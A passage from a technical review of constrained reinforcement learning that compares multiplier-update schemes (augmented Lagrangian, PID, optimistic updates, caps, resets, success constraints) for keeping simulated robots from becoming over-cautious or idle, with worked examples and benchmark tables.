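−∇J_R + max(0, λ + cg)∇J_C.

The effective multiplier, or weight on cost, is max(0, λ + c(J_C − d)). With λ = 0.5, c = 0.01 and d = 25, it is 0.85 at a cost of 60, 0.5 at a cost of 25 and 0.25 at a cost of zero. It falls below λ as soon as the cost drops below the limit d, much as it does under proportional control with K_P = c.

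This relief is limited because cost can't fall below zero, so the effective multiplier can't drop more than cd below λ. The maximum drop is 0.25 in the example, 0.05 if the cost limit is 5, and zero if the limit is zero. The squared penalty therefore helps an overcautious agent least when the cost limit is tight, which is also when λ falls most slowly.

Timing also matters, because a PI rule typically recalculates the penalty once per training iteration, whereas the augmented score changes as the policy changes within an iteration. In the worked example with a step size of 0.01, λ never settled under the basic update, even with a policy that responded instantly. With the squared penalty added at c = 0.01 and the same step size, λ goes to 0.157, 0.188 and 0.197, approaching its balancing value of 0.2 without passing it. This happens because the update sets the new λ to λ + cg, the value to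 which the policy has already adjusted. If λ starts at 1.5 after a long run of violations, it falls to 0.22 in seven updates.

These figures assume the policy reaches its best activity before every update. In the earlier example with a flat region, an idle agent may remain inactive even after its effective multiplier reaches zero, which happens once λ falls to 0.25.

### The damping matrix and its extra term

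Differentiating the equation for ẋ, as in the analysis of the undamped system, gives

ẍ + (A + c∇g∇gᵀ + cg∇²g)ẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The term c∇g∇gᵀ is the friction that proportional control provides. The term cg∇²g is zero at the limit, and elsewhere it adds or removes friction depending on the sign of the violation and the curvature of the cost. It removes friction when the cost is above the limit and its curve is levelling off, as might happen for a robot that already spends nearly all its time on hazards, or when the cost is below the limit and its curve bends upwards.

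PI control differs mostly in where this term is written. Under the PI rule, λ already includes the proportional part βg, so the matrix A contains βg∇²g without showing it separately. If β = c, the two methods move the policy identically in continuous time, consistent with the equivalence for equality constraints mentioned earlier.

### The cost of choosing c badly

A small c leaves most of the original oscillation, while a large c makes the score curve much more sharply in directions that change the cost than in directions that don't. In *Dual Techniques for Constrained Optimization*, Hager calls such a problem ill conditioned and rescales it (preconditioning) to remove the instabilities that the penalty causes.

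In the worked example, the curvature at the best policy is 40 + 10,000c. Gradient descent is stable there only if its step is smaller than 2 divided by the curvature, which is about 0.014 at c = 0.01 but 0.0002 at c = 1. In a policy with many parameters, such a small step also slows the learning of skills unrelated to the constraint. A large c also magnifies errors in the cost estimate. If the estimate is 10 too high, the effective multiplier rises by 0.1 at c = 0.01 and by 10 at c = 1.

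### APPO

*Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added the squared penalty to PPO. Its algorithm, APPO, applies PPO's clipping to the cost as well as the reward and uses the penalty strength, σ, as the step size for λ. The penalty starts to act when the cost is still λ/σ below the limit, before the agent breaks the constraint.

The APPO paper proves that a finite σ is enough for the augmented problem to have the same solutions as the original one. That value isn't known in advance, so APPO raises σ during training. It measures the gap between the cost and the limit, capping the gap at λ/σ when the cost is below the limit, and multiplies σ by a constant whenever the gap exceeds 1/σ. The published algorithm never lowers σ, so early violations can make later ones cause larger jumps in the penalty, even after λ has recovered.

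The tests covered eight tasks. In Run, a robot had to stay below half the speed of an unconstrained PPO agent. In Circle, it earned reward for moving fast near a circle without leaving a safe zone. The others were Goal and Button tasks. The baselines included the basic update (called PDO), PID control, penalty methods without a multiplier, and CPO. Each entry below gives return, then cost.

| Task (cost limit) | Basic update | PID | APPO |
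|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run (103.12) | 997.5 / 80.9 | 1,038.6 / 100.8 | 1,062.9 / 102.2 |
| Humanoid Run (20.14) | 4,953.5 / 13.7 | 4,989.8 / 16.6 | 4,989.2 / 18.8 |
| Ball Circle (3) | 727.6 / 2.7 | 761.1 / 2.6 | 768.1 / 2.3 |
| Car Circle (3) | 1,239.5 / 1.8 | 1,204.8 / 2.1 | 1,262.9 / 2.1 |
| Point Goal (25) | 16.2 / 22.2 | 11.3 / 24.8 | 23.6 / 24.3 |
| Car Goal (25) | 28.1 / 20.2 | 15.5 / 24.2 | 28.1 / 18.5 |
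| Point Button (25) | 6.6 / 17.8 | 2.3 / 20.1 | 8.6 / 20.4 |
| Car Button (25) | 1.8 / 23.9 | 1.0 / 20.7 | 2.2 / 23.9 |

APPO had the highest or tied-highest return among compliant methods on every task except Humanoid Run, where PID control led by less than one point. Many of the other gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. On Car Button, for example, the 95 per cent intervals were ±2.4 around APPO's return and ±52 around its cost.

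Dai and colleagues also plotted λ on Ant Run. Under the basic update, λ lagged well behind the cost, and the cost swung around the limit. PID control shortened the lag, and APPO settled closest to the limit with the least oscillation. In a test on Point Goal, they tuned several methods for a cost limit of 50 and then lowered the limit to 25. APPO adapted with the same settings, whereas the penalty methods without a multiplier seemed to need retuning.

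Dai and colleagues measured return, cost and oscillation, but not idleness. The Run tasks still allow an indirect check, because their cost depends on the robot's speed, so a stationary robot would use almost none of its allowance. The basic update left 22 per cent of the allowance unused on Ant Run and 32 per cent on Humanoid Run, compared with 1 and 7 per cent for APPO. The squared penalty thus reduced excess caution, but the robots were clearly running under either method.

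### A multiplier for every state

A limit on average cost allows an agent to be reckless in one place if it is careful elsewhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* instead sets a limit for every state, with a neural network that outputs a separate λ for each. Because ordinary gradient steps work poorly on such a network, the study's algorithm, SAC-ALaM, adds the squared penalty to soft actor-critic and replaces the gradient step with a target for each state:

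λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + c × violation(s)).

The network then learns to match these targets by ordinary regression, in several small steps after every 200 policy updates. When violations are large, the penalty strength c grows in steps of 1 per cent, up to a maximum of 5.

The strict version of the constraint allows no future cost, which would prevent any λ from falling. The researchers raised the limit to 0.1 to avoid overly conservative policies. With c at its maximum, the target can then be at most 0.5 below the current λ, so λ can fall somewhat.

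They also prove that λ never moves further from a balancing value during training. The proof assumes that each policy update finds the exact optimum, that reward is a concave function of the policy, and that cost is a convex function of it. These assumptions rule out the flat regions and local optima that could keep an agent idle.

The experiments used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and four million steps each. The baselines included SAC with the basic update, SAC with PID control, an SAC version of APPO, and a multiplier network trained by gradient ascent. SAC-ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost. PID control and the APPO variant reduced oscillation but often lowered return. The researchers describe both the PID agent and the older multiplier network as excessively conservative on the Button tasks.

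Removing the regression step while keeping the squared penalty increased oscillation and worsened both return and safety, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the result. Maps of the learned multipliers suggest how a bad multiplier network might discourage action. At high speeds, the older network gave almost every location a high penalty, while SAC-ALaM's network still distinguished hazards from open space. An agent that faces a high penalty everywhere has little to gain from steering more carefully. However, the study's label of "conservative" is based on return, cost and oscillation, not on how much the agents moved.

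### Diffusion policies

Most robot policies choose actions from a single bell curve. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, so it can represent several distinct good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the Lagrangian to steer these steps, making actions with better combined scores more likely. The paper reports that the plain Lagrangian made the landscape of scores irregular and training unstable.

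Their method, ALGD, uses the augmented Lagrangian, whose extra curvature smooths the landscape near the cost limit. They argue that this leaves the best policy unchanged at the optimal λ. Their formula only partly supports this, because it applies the squared penalty to the predicted cost of each action. If λ is positive, the augmented and plain scores agree only for actions whose cost is exactly at the limit. A policy that meets its limit on average by mixing low-cost and high-cost actions would then incur an extra penalty. When λ is zero, compliant actions incur no extra penalty, and λ did fall to zero in ALGD's published training curves.

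Cheng and colleagues tested ALGD on Safety Gym's Button and Push tasks and on four simulated walkers and runners with speed limits, using ten seeds. They compared it with PPO and SAC under the basic update, SAC with an augmented Lagrangian, an earlier conservative method called CAL, and a method that confines the agent to an estimated safe region. ALGD earned competitive rewards and met the cost limit on every task. The safe-region method was often too cautious, with low reward and low cost.

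Adding the augmented Lagrangian to ordinary SAC did not consistently improve results, so the diffusion policy may account for much of ALGD's success. It also made training take about 2.7 times as long as training SAC with the same kind of penalty.

On a Button task, penalty strengths between 0.5 and 2 gave the most stable learning. Weaker penalties left reward and cost highly variable. Much stronger ones concentrated the policy on a very small set of actions, which reduced exploration and performance. Those actions need not be inactive ones, but an agent that has stopped exploring would also have trouble escaping inaction. The experiments measured stability, reward and cost, but did not test separately for idleness.

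### The last policy and the average policy

A method can converge on average while its policy keeps oscillating. Suppose the robot from the three-policy example drives recklessly in five updates out of twelve and stands still in the other seven. Its average cost is exactly 25, which meets the limit, and its average reward is about 10. But the designer will deploy the policy from the final update, which is either reckless or idle.

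The usual proofs for primal-dual training show only that the average of all policies during training approaches the solution (average-iterate convergence), not that the current policy does (last-iterate convergence). Averaging the weights of the neural networks doesn't help, because the averaged network may behave like none of the originals. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, describe the alternative, a mixture policy, which stores every past policy and picks one at random to act. This takes a lot of memory, and the policy it picks may break the limit badly even if the mixture complies on average.

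### Optimistic updates

Moskovitz and colleagues designed their algorithm, ReLOAD, to make the last policy converge. They treat training as a game between the policy and the multiplier, in which each reacts to a move that the other is about to change. An optimistic update uses the most recent change as a forecast of the next one. If ∇ₖ is the current gradient and ∇ₖ₋₁ the previous one, it replaces ∇ₖ with

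2∇ₖ − ∇ₖ₋₁ = ∇ₖ + (∇ₖ − ∇ₖ₋₁).

On the product xy, ordinary simultaneous updates spiral away from the solution, while optimistic updates spiral towards it. With a learning rate of 0.1, 500 ordinary steps multiply the distance from the solution by about 12, and 500 optimistic steps reduce it to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

For the multiplier, the optimistic rule becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C,ₖ − d) + η(J_C,ₖ − J_C,ₖ₋₁)),

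which is a PI rule with both gains equal to η. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that optimism in one player isn't always enough, and on xy a single optimistic player only circles the solution. This doesn't contradict the success of PI control, which can use a larger proportional gain. With small steps on xy, any proportional gain moderately above η would bring the path inwards.

ReLOAD therefore makes the policy update optimistic too. A deep reinforcement learning agent can't simply reuse its previous gradient, because that gradient came from a different batch of experience. Instead, ReLOAD keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both the previous and current networks on the current batch. It also limits the size of each policy update. The proof of last-iterate convergence covers problems that the algorithm can represent exactly, and doesn't extend to neural networks.

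In a game called Catch, the agent moved a paddle to catch falling balls but could spend only a limited time on the left side. Under ordinary updates, λ spiked while the agent caught balls and lingered on the left, then dropped while the agent ignored the balls that fell there. Few published results show λ alongside behaviour, and this one includes a partial, temporary withdrawal from the task. With ReLOAD, the agent instead learned to wait on the right until the last moment.

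The researchers then chose five simulated robot tasks on which ordinary methods oscillate and ran each method with eight seeds. The table gives task reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. The fixed multiplier is the average final λ from the basic runs.

| Task (limited quantity) | Basic update | PID | Fixed λ | ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (height) | 354.5 | 408.1 | 356.7 | 549.0 |
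| Reacher (velocity) | 436.9 | 428.5 | 893.6 | 938.1 |
| Walker (velocity) | 195.9 | 300.1 | 118.1 | 321.0 |
| Quadruped (torque) | −254.8 | −232.2 | −328.4 | −137.0 |
| Humanoid (height) | 92.5 | 39.9 | −45.9 | 114.4 |

ReLOAD had the highest average on all five, although its leads over PID control on Walker's velocity task and over the basic update on Humanoid were well within the noise. On Walker's height task, its reward was 592, compared with 361 under the basic update, but its average violation was also higher, at 38.8 compared with 5.5.

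The walkers' final behaviour is closer to a test for idleness than anything in the augmented-Lagrangian studies. Under the basic update, the walker swung between walking and lying down and typically ended training in one of those two states, so it either broke the height limit or abandoned the task. ReLOAD's walker learned to move forward on its knees. Moskovitz and colleagues don't report how many runs ended with the walker lying down, and in those runs training may simply have stopped during that phase of the cycle. The Reacher arm also sometimes ended up motionless, but this isn't inaction collapse because the arm was inside its target area, where staying still earns the task reward.

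Fixing λ at its average produced the most extreme result. The humanoid earned a task reward of 0.0 in every run, compared with 686 under the oscillating multiplier. A robot that never got up would earn that score, though the average violation of 44.7 means that it did not fully satisfy the constraint either. Evidently, the average value of λ can be a poor penalty when applied from the start of training.

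Lu and colleagues obtain last-iterate convergence in another way. Their algorithm rewards randomness in the policy, which keeps the probability of every action above zero, and shrinks λ slightly before each update. If λ shrank by 1 per cent each time, an old violation would lose half its influence in 69 updates. Both features should in principle help an agent recover from an idle spell. Their method converged in a test with two options and one constraint, where a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating. But the test measured reward and violations rather than idleness, and it was far too simple to contain an idle trap.

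## Do caps, resets and gradual constraints prevent the collapse?

A designer can also keep the basic update mostly unchanged and cap the penalty, reset it once the agent complies, or introduce the constraint gradually. Most of these remedies shorten the period of excessive penalty but do little for an agent that stays idle after the penalty is gone. Each of them can also let an agent break its limit for longer.

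### Caps and anti-windup

A cap adds an upper bound to the basic update:

λ ← min(λ_max, max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))).

In the worked example, where λ balances at 0.2, 20 updates at full activity raised λ to 1.5. A cap of 0.5 stops the rise at the seventh update, and λ then falls back to 0.2 after 12 updates with an idle agent instead of 52.

If the cap is below the balancing value, the agent never complies. With a cap of 0.15, the agent settles at an activity of 0.67 and a cost of 44, above the limit of 25. A cap that is too high doesn't prevent inaction. In the three-policy example, the cap has to be between 0.25 and 0.75 to deter reckless driving without making the robot stop. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of the right penalty in advance, which an adaptive multiplier was supposed to make unnecessary.

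*BCPPO* caps λ at 50. It also rescales reward and cost to the same spread, so at the cap, cost counts 50 times as much as reward. Such a cap keeps λ finite, but an agent could become idle long before λ reached it.

Under PID control, λ is computed from a separately stored total, and capping λ doesn't stop that total from growing. *BCPPO* addresses this with an anti-windup rule, which rejects an addition to the total if λ would exceed its cap and the cost is still over the limit. The table applies this idea to the worked example, using only the integral term.

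| Rule | λ after 20 updates at full activity | Idle updates until λ is 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.5 | 52 |
| Cap of 0.5 on λ, total keeps growing | 0.5 | 52 |
| Cap of 0.5 with anti-windup | 0.5 | 10 |

In the second row, λ stays at the cap for 40 idle updates while the hidden total comes down.

Anti-windup has no effect while λ is below the cap, and *BCPPO*'s controller can build up a large stored total during that time. The controller adds this total to λ at every update instead of recalculating λ from it. If the cost exceeds a limit of 0.65 by 1 for ten updates, λ reaches about 3.15 with the published gains. If the agent then goes idle, the leftover total keeps adding to λ, which is still about 3.16 after eight idle updates.

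*BCPPO* tested its controller with and without anti-windup on three tasks, with five seeds each. On the Button task, removing anti-windup raised the average cost from 0.29 to 0.45 and the cost of the worst test episodes from 0.41 to 0.67. The results varied too much between seeds to be conclusive, but they suggest that removing it leads to too little enforcement rather than too much caution. This is probably because anti-windup also applies at the lower bound, where it stops a long period of compliance from making the total deeply negative. In the paper's main runs, λ was above zero in only 14 per cent of updates, so the lower bound probably mattered more than the cap.

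*SPPID* also guards the lower bound. It stores a value ξ and sets

λ = max(0, ξ + K_P(J_C − d)),

while ξ moves towards λ at a rate K_I. When the agent is far enough below its limit, λ is zero and ξ decays towards zero. This is slower than the basic update would be. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and ξ = 1.5, idling removes the penalty at once, but ξ takes about 200 updates to fall to 0.2. If the agent resumes work at its limit before then, most of the old penalty returns. The rule has convergence proofs for convex problems, but it isn't a cure for penalties that have built up too far.

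### Normalised multipliers

Roy and colleagues bound the multipliers by making all the weights add up to 1. Each constraint k has a parameter z_k, and its multiplier is

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

where a₀ is a constant. The reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀. With one constraint and a₀ = 0, the reward has half the weight at z = 0 and under 5 per cent at z = 3.

Normalisation kept learning stable in a test with a constraint that could not be met, because it limits the size of each policy update. It doesn't limit the ratio of the cost's weight to the reward's weight, which is exp(z) in this example and grows without bound as z increases. Adding constraints also reduces the reward's weight. With five constraints and every parameter at zero, the reward has one sixth of the total weight.

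Roy and colleagues trained a video-game character that could satisfy each of five behavioural constraints when they imposed them one at a time. When they imposed all five together, with normalised multipliers, the character obeyed the constraints but failed its navigation task completely. Roy and colleagues say it settled on "a trivial behavior" that was very hard to leave without breaking a constraint. A modified version of the method, described below, found a better policy that also obeyed the constraints.

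This is one of the closest published cases to inaction collapse. It lasted through a 10-million-step run, and the multipliers could not have grown without bound. Evidence is missing on whether the character stood still and whether the penalties had eased while it was stuck.

### Separating or averaging the running total

Integral separation leaves large violations out of the stored total. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* applies it to a probability constraint, such as requiring a car to keep its distance with 99.9 per cent probability. The violation Δ is 0.999 minus the current probability of being safe. The stored total grows by Δ if Δ is at most 0.05, by 0.3Δ if Δ is between 0.05 and 0.2, and not at all if Δ is above 0.2.

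Integral separation addresses an extreme form of the slow decline described earlier. A perfectly safe car has Δ = −0.001, so the total can fall by only 0.001 per update. If the car is safe 60 per cent of the time, one ordinary update adds 0.399 to the total, which takes 399 perfectly safe updates to undo. With integral separation, the same update adds nothing to the total. If the car is safe 90 per cent of the time, an update with integral separation adds 0.03 instead of the ordinary 0.099.

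The researchers trained a simulated car to follow another car quickly and closely, starting from five deliberately unsafe policies. Without separation, the total rose sharply and the car soon became completely safe, but the total then declined so slowly that the reward stayed poor. With separation, the problem disappeared. The study plots the total alongside safety and reward, which makes it unusually direct evidence that early violations can cause lasting overcaution. But the penalty stayed high throughout, so the study doesn't show caution persisting after the penalty eased. It also doesn't report that the car stopped.

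While the total is frozen, only the proportional term enforces the constraint. If that term is too weak to bring the violation below 0.2, the total never starts to grow and the agent may stay unsafe. A controller with no proportional term would never penalise a very unsafe starting policy. The study used a proportional gain of 15, which gives an immediate penalty of about 6 at Δ = 0.399. In a separate test with a 90 per cent requirement, varying the gains changed the results only modestly.

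*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* replaces the total with a weighted average:

I ← I + w(Δ − I), with w between 0 and 1.

Old violations then count for less over time. In the worked example with w = 0.1, I reaches 66 instead of 1,500 after 20 updates at full activity, then falls below zero after 13 idle updates.

The fading also removes the steady penalty that holds an agent at its limit. When the cost is at the limit, Δ is zero and I drifts towards zero, so λ stays positive only if the agent keeps exceeding the limit. If λ = 0.02 × I, the agent in the worked example settles at a cost of about 34 instead of 25. A larger gain brings the cost closer to the limit but also makes the penalty react more strongly to early violations.

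The study compared this rule with ordinary PID control on one task, in which a car had to reach goals. PID control often broke the limit and its reward was erratic, while the averaged version stayed within it and earned a good reward. The published pseudocode differs from the equation because it applies only positive adjustments to I. An implementation that followed it literally would never lower the average, so the accumulated penalty would be permanent.

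### Resetting λ to zero

Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) introduced a more drastic remedy, called dual restarts, in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*. In the neural networks they trained, a gate switches each group of parameters on or off, and a constraint limits the expected share of active gates. They noticed that the network keeps switching off gates after it has met the limit, an overshoot that Sohrabi and colleagues later measured.

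Their rule applies the usual update while the constraint is broken and otherwise sets

λ ← 0.

With a reset, the multiplier λ in the worked example drops from 1.5 to zero after one idle update, instead of taking 52 updates to reach 0.2. The reset has a basis in game theory, since zero is the multiplier's best response to a policy that is under its limit.

On an image-recognition task, a fixed penalty left over 80 per cent of gates active across several orders of magnitude of penalty strength, but the share suddenly fell below 40 per cent when the penalty grew stronger still. The constrained method consistently reached the requested share across a wide range of targets. Gallego-Posada and colleagues also report that oscillations soon settled around networks that met the constraint, and that accuracy remained competitive. These results support the constrained approach as a whole but don't isolate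 the effect of the resets.

Resets are riskier in reinforcement learning because the cost is uncertain. The expected share of active gates can be computed exactly from the network's parameters, so the algorithm can check whether the constraint holds. A robot's average cost has to be estimated from a sample of episodes. Suppose the true cost is 30, the limit is 25 and the estimate has a standard error of 10. About 31 per cent of estimates will then fall below 25, and each of them will reset the penalty to zero. With the worked example's step size, λ would rarely exceed 0.1, half the value it needs.

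Exact measurements don't fully solve the problem. The best policy in the worked example has a cost of exactly 25 and needs λ = 0.2 to stay there, but the reset rule sets λ to zero at that point. If the policy also reacts slowly, the agent may repeat a cycle of 20 updates at full activity and one idle, with an average cost of about 95. Requiring several compliant estimates before each reset would prevent some mistaken resets but lengthen the idle spell.

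A reset also doesn't guarantee that an idle agent will start moving, because an agent in the flat region described earlier can stay there even when λ = 0.

### When the multiplier vanishes

A multiplier that is too small can cause a failure that training measurements don't reveal. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, trained a controller for a heavy hybrid vehicle whose battery had to end each trip between 54.8 and 55.2 per cent charged. Their update raises the multiplier λ by 3 per cent after any violation and lowers it by 1 per cent otherwise, then keeps it between a cap and a floor set at 30 per cent of the cap.

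During training, the controller varies its actions at random and the algorithm checks whether trips end with a charge in the permitted range, but in use the controller always takes its central action. The final charge depends nonlinearly on the actions, so a controller can pass the check in training and miss the range in use. Rownak and colleagues prove a bound on this gap between training and use. The bound grows with the curvature of the response and the amount of random variation.

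Without a floor, the penalty weight λ fell by 1 per cent per update once the varied trips complied, and ended at 2 to 11 per cent of its starting value. The controller then kept all six test routes within the range for only 20 updates in a row. The penalty had faded because no violations showed up in the training check, although the controller still needed correcting in actual use.

The evidence for the floor itself is less clear. Rownak and colleagues retrained once for each change. With floors between 5 and 75 per cent of the cap, the compliant stretch lasted from 0 to 200 updates, so at least one floor did worse than having no floor. A high multiplier was also not enough on its own. When they removed an extra training signal that guided the battery towards the right charge, the multipliers rose to their caps, but some trips still ended with the charge as much as 12 percentage points below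 the range.

A floor on λ is also more dangerous under an ordinary cost limit than it is for the vehicle. The vehicle is penalized only when it misses the permitted range, so a large λ adds nothing once it complies. In the worked example, λ applies to all activity, so a floor of 0.3 would hold the agent at an activity of 0.33. The agent would earn 6.7 instead of 10 and use less than half of its cost allowance throughout training.

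### Starting values and gradual constraints

The designer can also try to prevent a large penalty from building up by changing how training starts, most simply by choosing λ's starting value. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound similar to Paternain and colleagues', in which part of the remaining error grows with the square of the distance between λ's starting and balancing values. In the worked example, that part is 42 times as large when λ starts at 1.5 as when it starts at zero.

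The bound does not distinguish between a starting value that is too high and one that is too low. In practice, a low value can allow early violations, while a high one can discourage the agent before it has learned the task, though Tan and colleagues' drones, described earlier, recovered from a starting value more than three times the final one.

The bound also includes the error left by each policy update, and this error depends on the policy's learning rate. In the study's simulated car test, a rate of 0.0006 worked better at λ = 1 and a rate of 0.0003 worked better at λ = 5. The study's method therefore lowers the policy's learning rate as λ rises. Across four environments, this performed as well as or better than fixed rates and made training more stable. Smaller steps during a spike in λ might also keep the policy from moving as far towards inaction, though the proofs assume a simpler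 optimisation problem than is usual in reinforcement learning.

A gradually tightened limit reduces the violations that add to λ. Suppose the limit in the worked example falls evenly from 100 to 25 over 20 updates. An agent at full activity exceeds it by 3.75 at the first update, 7.5 at the second, and 75 at the last. λ reaches 0.79 instead of 1.5, and an idle agent needs 24 updates to bring it back to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues' moving target, described earlier, works the same way. If the schedule is too slow, however, the agent spends much of its training learning behaviour that the final limit forbids.

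A penalty curriculum changes the weight of the penalty and leaves the limit alone. The one that Hwangbo and colleagues used against standing still multiplies the penalties on movement by a factor k, which starts at 0.3 and changes at each iteration according to

k ← k^0.997.

Because k is below 1, raising it to a power slightly below 1 makes it larger. The factor rises from 0.3 to 0.301 after one iteration, 0.41 after 100 and 0.94 after 1,000. The reward for following commands keeps its full weight throughout, so the robot learns to walk first and to walk smoothly later.

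On the real robot, the final controller used an average of 78 watts of mechanical power, compared with 97 for the best existing controller, and followed speed commands more accurately. Late penalties can therefore still refine a gait. Aractingi and colleagues' comparison on a smaller robot, described earlier, is better evidence that the gradual start itself helps. But the schedule doesn't respond to what the robot is doing. If training stopped after 100 iterations, the robot would have trained with less than half the intended penalty, and some habits may be hard to change later.

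### Adding a constraint on success

Roy and colleagues got their character out of its trivial behaviour by adding a constraint requiring it to reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes. This constraint's multiplier grows when the character fails the task, just as the others grow when it breaks a behavioural rule. An idle agent violates the new constraint, so the pressure to act increases for as long as it stays idle.

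Success can be hard to find by chance, so a second version also strengthens the ordinary reward, which gives credit for progress towards the goal. It replaces the reward's weight λ₀ with

max(λ₀, λ_success).

Suppose a₀ = 0, the five behavioural constraints have z = 2 and the success constraint has z = 3. The reward's weight then rises from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

With the success constraint, the character learned to reach its goal and satisfy all five behavioural constraints. The second version learned the task much faster. It also worked in a larger game world with four behavioural constraints, though training there took up to 50 million steps. The success constraint is the most direct remedy here for lasting inaction, because it gives an inactive agent a growing incentive to move rather than only removing the penalty that stopped it.

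The method works by letting the agent break its behavioural constraints while it learns a better policy. If the success target is too high, the agent may never stop breaking them. If no policy could reach the goal 99 per cent of the time within the other limits, for example, the success multiplier would keep growing and push the agent over those limits. Roy and colleagues note that a demanding target gives priority to success, while a lax one mainly helps the agent leave its starting point.

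### Early violations in simulation and on real equipment

Most of these remedies reduce the penalty during the period when the agent is least safe. This is usually worthwhile in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. Hwangbo and colleagues trained their walking policies on nine days of simulated experience in about four hours. A fall ended one attempt and started another. They could let the simulated robot move badly at first because only the finished policy would run on the real 32-kilogram machine.

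On real equipment, early violations can break the robot or injure someone, and later compliance doesn't undo the damage. Hwangbo and colleagues kept training in simulation partly because a controller may behave suddenly and chaotically while it is learning. A low cap, a false reset or a lenient opening schedule would prolong this chaotic phase. Where every violation matters, some temporary inactivity may be less harmful than further violations.

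Training in simulation first avoids much of this conflict if the simulator is realistic enough. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trained a navigation policy on a simple model with added uncertainty, then ran it on a wheeled robot. The robot steered around a slow obstacle. When the obstacle moved faster, the robot stopped, waited for it to pass and avoided a collision.

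## How can an overreacting multiplier be told apart from a constraint that is too strict?

Most of these remedies assume that the penalty is higher than necessary. If the cost limit itself allows no useful work, lowering the penalty only makes the agent break the limit.

An overreacting multiplier and a constraint that is too strict can produce the same final scores. In the worked example, an agent facing λ = 1.5 settles at an activity of about 0.07, with a reward of 1.3 and a cost of 0.44. If the limit is 25, λ is 7.5 times what it should be, and the agent gives up 87 per cent of the reward it could earn. If the limit is 0.44, the same λ is correct and no compliant policy earns more. Resetting λ to 0.2 would solve the problem in the first case but push the cost to 56 times the limit in the second.

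### The slope of the return-cost frontier

To tell these cases apart, a designer needs to know the highest return a policy can achieve at each level of cost. If we plot every policy with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, the upper edge of the plotted points is the return-cost frontier, also known as the Pareto frontier. No policy has both a higher return and a lower cost than a policy on this frontier.

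An agent that maximises J_R − λJ_C moves along the frontier until one more unit of cost adds exactly λ to its return. Where the frontier is a smooth curve that flattens as cost rises, this means

dR/dC = λ.

The balancing multiplier is therefore the slope of the frontier at the cost limit. In the worked example, a reward of 20a and a cost of 100a² give R = 2√C, whose slope, 1/√C, is 0.2 at a cost of 25 and 1.5 at a cost of 0.44. With the three driving policies, the frontier has a slope of 0.75 from standing still to careful driving and 0.25 from careful to reckless driving. A λ of 0.7 is therefore far above the balancing multiplier if the limit is 25, but slightly below it if the limit is 10.

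*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tests a method that learns which of several controllers to use. In one test, tightening the limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the best multiplier from 0.11 to 6.04. In another, tightening a limit on discomfort from 30 to 2 kelvin-hours a day raised it only from 0.10 to 0.34. A large λ is therefore not evidence of overreaction unless the designer knows the slope.

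### Eight measured frontiers

Spoor and colleagues estimated frontiers for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four of them, the Point robot circles a zone, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant move forwards as fast as they can under a speed constraint. For each task, they trained PPO with each of the 25 fixed multipliers mentioned earlier and took its average return and cost over the last 5 per cent of training as one point on the frontier.

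The researchers then picked the fixed multiplier that matched each cost limit and compared it with the basic update and with PID control. With two limits per task and ten seeds per setting, there were 2,480 runs in total, each 35 million steps long. Each entry below lists return, then cost, and the last column shows which method had the highest return among those that met the cost limit.

| Task (cost limit) | Fixed λ | Basic update | PID | Best compliant |
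|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (10) | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 | Fixed |
| Circle (25) | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 | PID |
| Goal (10) | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 | Basic |
| Goal (25) | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 | None |
| Button (10) | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 | Basic |
| Button (25) | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 | PID |
| Push (10) | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 | Basic |
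| Push (25) | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 | PID |
| Hopper (25) | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 | Basic |
| Hopper (400) | 1,980 / 428.9 | 1,683 / 357.8 | 1,713 / 347.5 | PID |
| Walker2d (25) | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 | Basic |
| Walker2d (400) | 4,334 / 410.2 | 3,400 / 381.7 | 4,089 / 417.8 | Basic |
| HalfCheetah (25) | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 | PID |
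| HalfCheetah (400) | 4,089 / 283.8 | 2,940 / 315.4 | 3,366 / 387.0 | Fixed |
| Ant (25) | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 | PID |
| Ant (400) | 4,023 / 506.3 | 2,727 / 323.5 | 2,204 / 376.7 | Basic |

The basic update performed best in seven of the 16 comparisons, PID control in six and the fixed multiplier in two. Walker2d was the only task where the same method did best at both limits. Many of the margins are small compared with the differences between seeds.

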